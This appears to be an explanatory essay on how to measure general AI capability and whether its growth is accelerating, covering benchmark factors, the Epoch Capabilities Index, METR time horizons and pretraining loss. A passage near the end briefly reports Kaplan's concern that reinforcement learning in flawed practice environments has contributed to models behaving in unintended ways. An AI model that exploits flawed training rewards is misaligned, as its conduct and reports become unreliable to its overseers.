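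Something similar could be true of language models. Nearly every benchmark requires a model to read a question in English, work out what kind of answer is needed, and put the answer in the right form. A model that is bad at any of these will lose marks in every subject. Companies also train their models on overlapping collections of text, and a model trained on text that covers more subjects will do better in most of them. Abilities in different subjects would then have more in common than cups and wheels, which share no parts, but much less than if a single reasoning ability produced every success.

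Another possibility is that developers improve many unrelated skills at the same time, working on each separately, because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI calls the shared dimension *contingent* if this is the explanation. It calls the dimension *deep* if one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so that raising it improves performance on them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

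Epoch AI found a hint in its second component that different abilities take separate work to improve. Models scored high on this component if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence for the contingent explanation.

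Anthropic's models have since proved VP ≠ VNP and settled the invariant subspace problem, so any weakness at mathematics didn't last. But those results don't show whether the improvement came from general progress or from new work on their mathematical skills. Developers have been paying for specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. They would have little reason to do so if general training alone improved every skill enough, although practice in one industry could still help in others.

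A better test would use tasks that developers had no reason to prepare for. Haznitrama and colleagues come close to this with three tests that psychologists use on people: finding the missing piece of a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined scores had a correlation of 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, so the shared factor extends to at least some unusual tasks. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. They had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though only six models had taken both. Visual puzzles may therefore require an ability that the usual benchmarks hardly measure, but we would need many more models to be sure.

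Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, rather than one, among 29 models and 27 tasks. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses individual questions instead of total scores and also finds three: quantitative reasoning, practical common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. However, it separates the factors with Varimax, a method that keeps them uncorrelated and so divides any ability common to all the questions among the three. Its result is therefore compatible with a strong general factor.

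The number of factors matters less if a single index predicts most of what people want to know. Zhu tested this by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement was reliable with the simpler statistical methods, which also predicted best, but it reversed with more flexible ones. Some structure beyond general capability probably exists, but it adds little to a prediction.

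These findings count against the simplest form of the tool reading, in which each ability is separate and improves at its own pace. They are weaker evidence against a version in which the abilities are separate but developers improve them together. A company with plenty of money could work on every skill at once, and its models would then be good at everything compared with other models of the same date. To distinguish this from a single underlying ability, researchers would have to know how much work went into each skill, and developers rarely publish that.

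### People and AI systems on the same scales

These factors describe differences among language models, and they depend on which systems are tested. If researchers added a chess program, AlphaFold and a pocket calculator to the sample, the general factor would get weaker, because each of these would score very highly on one test and fail the rest.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that people and models struggle with different parts of the same task. People averaged 81% on the picture version of the pattern test but only about 44% on the version with letters and symbols, while models generally did better with text. When searching for tokens, people mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened. The models had a complete record of every move but still made mistakes using it. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 when given an added written description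 that contained no new information.

A single scale can't represent how people's abilities differ from those of AI models. Most people solve abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

In September 2026 researchers therefore extended the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, to four scales. They treated nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test takers alongside the models. Each test taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights for how much it relies on each ability. They named each scale after the benchmarks that relied on it most.

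| Scale | Typical tests | Best AI models compared with people, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | difficult questions in chemistry, biology and physics | probably above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | long programming and office tasks | about level with skilled generalists |
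| Older question answering | reading and school science tests | unclear, because nobody had run most of these tests on recent models |

The four scales predicted left-out scores much better than one scale did. The comparisons with people are less secure. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark, and separate runs of the calculation didn't agree on what the scales were until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some groups of people differently, and in those four the best models were still worse than average people at abstract puzzles.

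The name of a scale can also be broader than what its tests measure. Every model since 2023 scored higher than every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but nobody thinks the chatbots of 2023 were better scientists than a committee of experts. The questions mostly test whether someone knows a little about everything in a field, and a chemist who has specialized for years may not remember much of the rest of chemistry.

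If the trend stayed linear, the researchers expected the best models to match experts on abstract puzzles in spring 2027. That date may be too late, since GPT-6.2 Astra got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 in November.

Four scales are compatible with a strong general factor among AI models, because one model can be ahead of another on all four. They do limit what we can infer from a single number. A model that is much better than another at science questions is probably better at programming too, but a model that is better than a person at science questions may still be far worse than that person at visual puzzles.

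## Is general capability accelerating, or does the scale make it look so?

A single number for general capability leaves out a lot, but it lets researchers compare models from different years. Many people plot such a number against time and judge the speed of progress from the slope. An upward bend shows acceleration only if equal steps on the vertical axis stand for equal gains in capability. The Celsius scale meets this condition for temperature, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 70 to 80, but scales of AI capability may not.

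### One record on three scales

Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each model can handle tasks twice as long as the previous one.

| Year | Task length at which the model succeeds half the time | Doublings since year 0 | Share of one-hour tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 60 minutes | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 120 minutes | 3 | 67% |
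| 4 | 240 minutes | 4 | 80% |

Every column describes the same five models, but the trend depends on the scale. Measured in minutes, progress is accelerating, with the yearly gain growing from 15 to 120. Measured in doublings, progress is steady at one per year. On the one-hour tasks, progress speeds up and then slows down, with gains of 13, 17, 17 and 13 percentage points.

More data of this kind wouldn't show which column to trust. We could take any score that keeps rising and relabel each level with the date a model first reached it. Progress on the new scale would be exactly one year per year, no matter how fast the old score had risen. Nobody would want such a scale, but we can't rule it out from the scores alone. We need some other reason to think a scale's units are equal.

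### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that every score follows the same formula:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

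Suppose two models take a benchmark with steepness α = 1. One scores 88%, which puts it 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) is about 0.88. The other scores 27%, which puts it 1 unit below, because σ(−1) is about 0.27. The models are 3 units apart. If α were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart. Nobody knows these values in advance, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce all the known scores.

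Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model with 160 isn't twice as capable as one with 80. But Epoch AI says that the scale is linear, and that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous high, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. These scores were about 24 points higher than that of GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier, in August 2025. That is a gain of about 19 points a year, which is faster than Epoch's estimate, but a rate calculated up to a record-breaking model will usually be too high.

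### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture. A model's *time horizon* is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed some tasks easy enough for GPT-2 and others hard enough for the models of 2025, and no single benchmark had both. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks. One has 66 small steps in software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds each, and another has tasks that give experts eight hours to make progress.

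For each model, METR fits a curve much like Epoch AI's:

probability of success = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's time horizon. If *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. With natural logarithms and α = 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has about a 33% chance at a two-hour task, about a 67% chance at a half-hour task and an 80% chance at a 15-minute task. This formula gives the last column of the table above. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can be relied on for an hour's work.

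*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on a revision in early 2026, horizons had doubled about every three and a half months across models released since 2024, or grown roughly tenfold a year.

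By then, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR's estimate of 12 hours for the model had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned readers on Twitter to take the noise in these estimates seriously.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the earlier doubling time at four months and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

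### Pretraining loss

After *pretraining*, the first stage of training, developers also track how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage it hasn't seen, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be 0 for a perfect predictor and about 0.69 for a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half.

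In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

These numbers don't depend on a choice of exam questions, but equal falls in loss may not be equal gains in capability. All text is partly unpredictable, so there is a lowest possible loss, and nobody knows what it is. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach that minimum, with smaller falls in loss corresponding to larger gains in intelligence.

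Pretraining loss has recently been falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

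### Where do the units come from?

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argued that the units of all these measures are unequal, or at least that nobody has shown them to be equal. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but much weaker evidence of *how much* better, which we need to know to detect acceleration.

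In the ECI, the size of a unit depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. On that curve, the step from 50% to 99% on a benchmark is twice as large as the step from 99% to 99.9%. If Epoch AI had used the cumulative bell curve, which looks very similar, the first step would be three times as large. Lewis considers this a minor problem in practice. Most reasonable curves would give similar overall results, and a model's index correlates at about 0.97 with its simple rank.

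A greater difficulty is that Epoch AI has to assume that every benchmark follows the same curve, differing only in difficulty and steepness. Without that assumption, the data can only be used to rank the models. Benchmark designers also try to write tests that current models find hard but not impossible, so the tests used to measure capability change along with it.

Lewis questions whether minutes are the right unit for time horizons. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If each minute is an equal gain in capability, this 426-minute upgrade within one family of models would be a bigger advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. Lewis grants that the estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain and that the step is smaller on horizons for 80% success, at about 40% of everything before it. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5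 was larger than everything before it on both the original measure and the 80% one.

METR usually plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same space. On that axis, the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, compared with about nine from GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.5. This is a much more believable picture of a minor version update, but the same axis also makes the exponential curve look nearly straight.

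Lewis suspects that time horizons grow exponentially because of how human completion times scale, rather than because of how AI improves. As tasks get steadily harder, the time a person needs tends to multiply. Someone who can answer a times-table question in a second might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem from a graduate mathematics exam. If equal steps in difficulty multiply human time by equal factors, a model that improves at a constant rate will have an exponentially growing time horizon. Lewis finds that a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of METR's tasks it solves.

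The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's engineers did some tasks from its own code about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to set the human times. If METR had timed faster people, every model would have had a shorter horizon on these tasks, but the doubling time might not have changed.

Lewis is just as sceptical about loss, which he compares to reaction time. Reaction time has good units and correlates weakly with intelligence, but a person who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent. Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature, because mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates and thermometers made from them disagreed. They solved it by alternately improving their instruments and their theory. AI researchers don't yet have a theory that could do this for capability.

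METR accepts some of these limits. In its *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, Thomas Kwa responded to misreadings of time horizons in January 2026, and in March Alexander Barry examined how modelling choices change the estimates. One could also defend horizons as a measure of useful work, since employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis replies that a model that can do eight-hour tasks can't necessarily do a day's work, which includes meetings, interruptions and unclear instructions.

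### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The doubling time of METR's horizons shortened in about 2024, and the change is still visible on a logarithmic axis. The ECI also began to rise faster that year. In April 2026, before Lewis's critique, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration was real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to earlier models' results on each of four measures. They then checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models.

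Separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning predicted progress better than a single line on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The general conclusion held when the researchers repeated the analysis with daily interpolated scores, so that companies couldn't appear to speed up just by releasing models more often.

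The fourth measure, based on a set of machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers hadn't concentrated on. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

Lewis attributes the same results to changes in the tests. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are good at. Suppose a new model gains 10 points in mathematics and none in reading. An index rises by 2.5 points if mathematics makes up a quarter of it, and by 7.5 points if mathematics makes up three quarters. The ECI doesn't use fixed weights like these, but new benchmarks can still make it favour what new models do well. Lewis found that benchmarks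 from 2024 onwards separated models about one and a half times as sharply as older benchmarks did.

A change in the tests would have to be fairly abrupt to produce the pattern of 2024. Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but it can't create a sudden bend. Suppose progress speeds up from 10 points a year to 20 at a certain score. If we stretch the scale so that each point near that score counts as three, the rates become 30 and 60, so the rate still doubles. To remove the bend, the amount of stretching would have to change suddenly at exactly that score.

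METR's tasks may contain such a change. Lewis observes that progress speeds up when models have solved about a quarter of them, roughly where the very short tasks end and longer ones begin. Small differences between models matter more on long tasks because they build up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of 20-step tasks, while one at 97% completes 54%. Steady improvement at single steps could therefore look slow on the short tasks and fast on the long ones.

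In support of this, editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed surprisingly lowers its time horizon by about a quarter. A single curve has to fit both short and long tasks, and better results on the short ones make it steeper, so it falls to 50% success at a shorter task length. If Lewis is right, the ECI and METR's horizons had the same fault at the same time, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

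Both explanations fit the WeirdML result. Epoch AI would expect no acceleration where developers hadn't directed their training, and Lewis would expect none on a single benchmark with no join between old and new tests. Models that lag behind the leaders, such as small or open-weight ones, could help distinguish the two explanations. If a join in the tests causes the bend, the trend for these models should bend at the same score as the leaders' trend, but at a later date. If reasoning training causes it, their trend should bend when their developers adopt that training, whatever the models' scores.

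Developers made a real advance in 2024, when models trained to reason at length solved problems that very similar models without this training couldn't. This supports a jump in ability, but the claim that progress then stayed two to three times as fast depends much more on the scale. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that show acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Even a real speed-up on them might not extend to general capability.

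### Kaplan's objections to loss

The loss data cover the same period and show no speed-up in 2024. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree not to let loss fall below certain limits until they could better monitor their models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited the lack of a speed-up as an argument against relying on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not account for *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success.

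The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also hardly differ in loss, but score 130, 133 and 140.

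Kaplan also warns that companies could easily make their losses look worse to stay within a limit. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. This concern matters less for the data OpenAI has published so far, since no limit on loss existed when it trained those models.

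Kaplan's remaining objection is more about safety than measurement. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much progress doesn't show up in loss. Among models with the same loss, the ECI score still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% interval: 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. The proportion may be different for the leading closed models, but the result supports Kaplan's point that capability can improve while loss stays flat.

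### What happened in 2026?

The sevenfold speed-up in OpenAI's loss is a sharp bend, so smooth stretching of the scale can't explain it. But it may have more to do with how slowly OpenAI's pretraining had been improving before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

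gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI was catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, improvements that might have arrived gradually arrived all at once. The averages are consistent with this. Loss fell by about 0.15 in the three and a half years between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model with a loss of 0.76 in autumn 2026. That is about 0.04 a year, or about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times. OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

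The measurement could also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the concern that, because OpenAI tests loss on its own code and newer models train on more code, they might predict code much better without improving as much at everything else. Ivanov found little difference between testing open-weight models on code and on ordinary web pages, which makes this explanation less likely, although OpenAI's models could differ.

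Whatever made loss fall faster, the ECI has not risen anywhere near seven times faster. Seven times its earlier trend would be about 98 points a year, but the best models gained only about 24 points over GPT-5 in 15 months. The large change in how fast loss fell therefore led to a much smaller change in measured capability.

The evidence for a moderate speed-up at Anthropic is stronger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information, including results for unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with research. It also says that Anthropic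 redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump, when the larger Mythos models appeared, with the same pace of progress before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but they do so only if the earlier period also includes unreleased models, since a company usually has something better than its latest product. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. Progress still accelerates on this fit, but the lasting increase in pace is smaller.

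### Acceleration on any reasonable scale

Measuring capability in money, hours or the share of jobs done avoids arguments about units, because these quantities already have them. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Even with such units, which group improved more depends on the arithmetic. The shorter tasks gained slightly more percentage points (23 against 22), but the success rate rose by a factor of 2.7 on the longer tasks and only 2 on the shorter ones. These figures also can't show whether progress sped up between March and October, because that would take results from at least three dates.

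Ramez Naam compares such figures with forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. From June to October, the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend suggests. This is a good reason not to apply METR's doubling time to office work. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, because researchers may give their agents messier jobs as the agents improve.

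METR has also tried measuring capability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though this figure is very uncertain. The agents' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. If METR repeated the test with each new generation of models, it could track the trend in dollars, a unit that doesn't depend on a fitted curve, but only for one kind of work.

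To show convincingly that general capability is accelerating, researchers would first need to test old and new models on the same large set of tasks, including work that a computer can't grade, such as choosing a research direction. Improvement would have to speed up whether they measured it by successes, doublings of task length or the cost of getting the same results. If it sped up on only one of these scales, the choice of scale could explain the apparent acceleration.

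A sudden bend in the trend would be stronger evidence of acceleration than a gradual curve, provided that no new tests entered the comparison at that point. The bend should also appear at about the same date in models from several companies, even if their scores are far apart, because a fault at one level of the scale wouldn't affect them all at once. The faster pace would also have to continue, because if two years of delayed improvements arrive together, loss or test scores will change quickly for some months and then return to their old rate of change. OpenAI's new trend is less than a year old, so we can't yet tell whether it reflects lasting acceleration or a company catching up.
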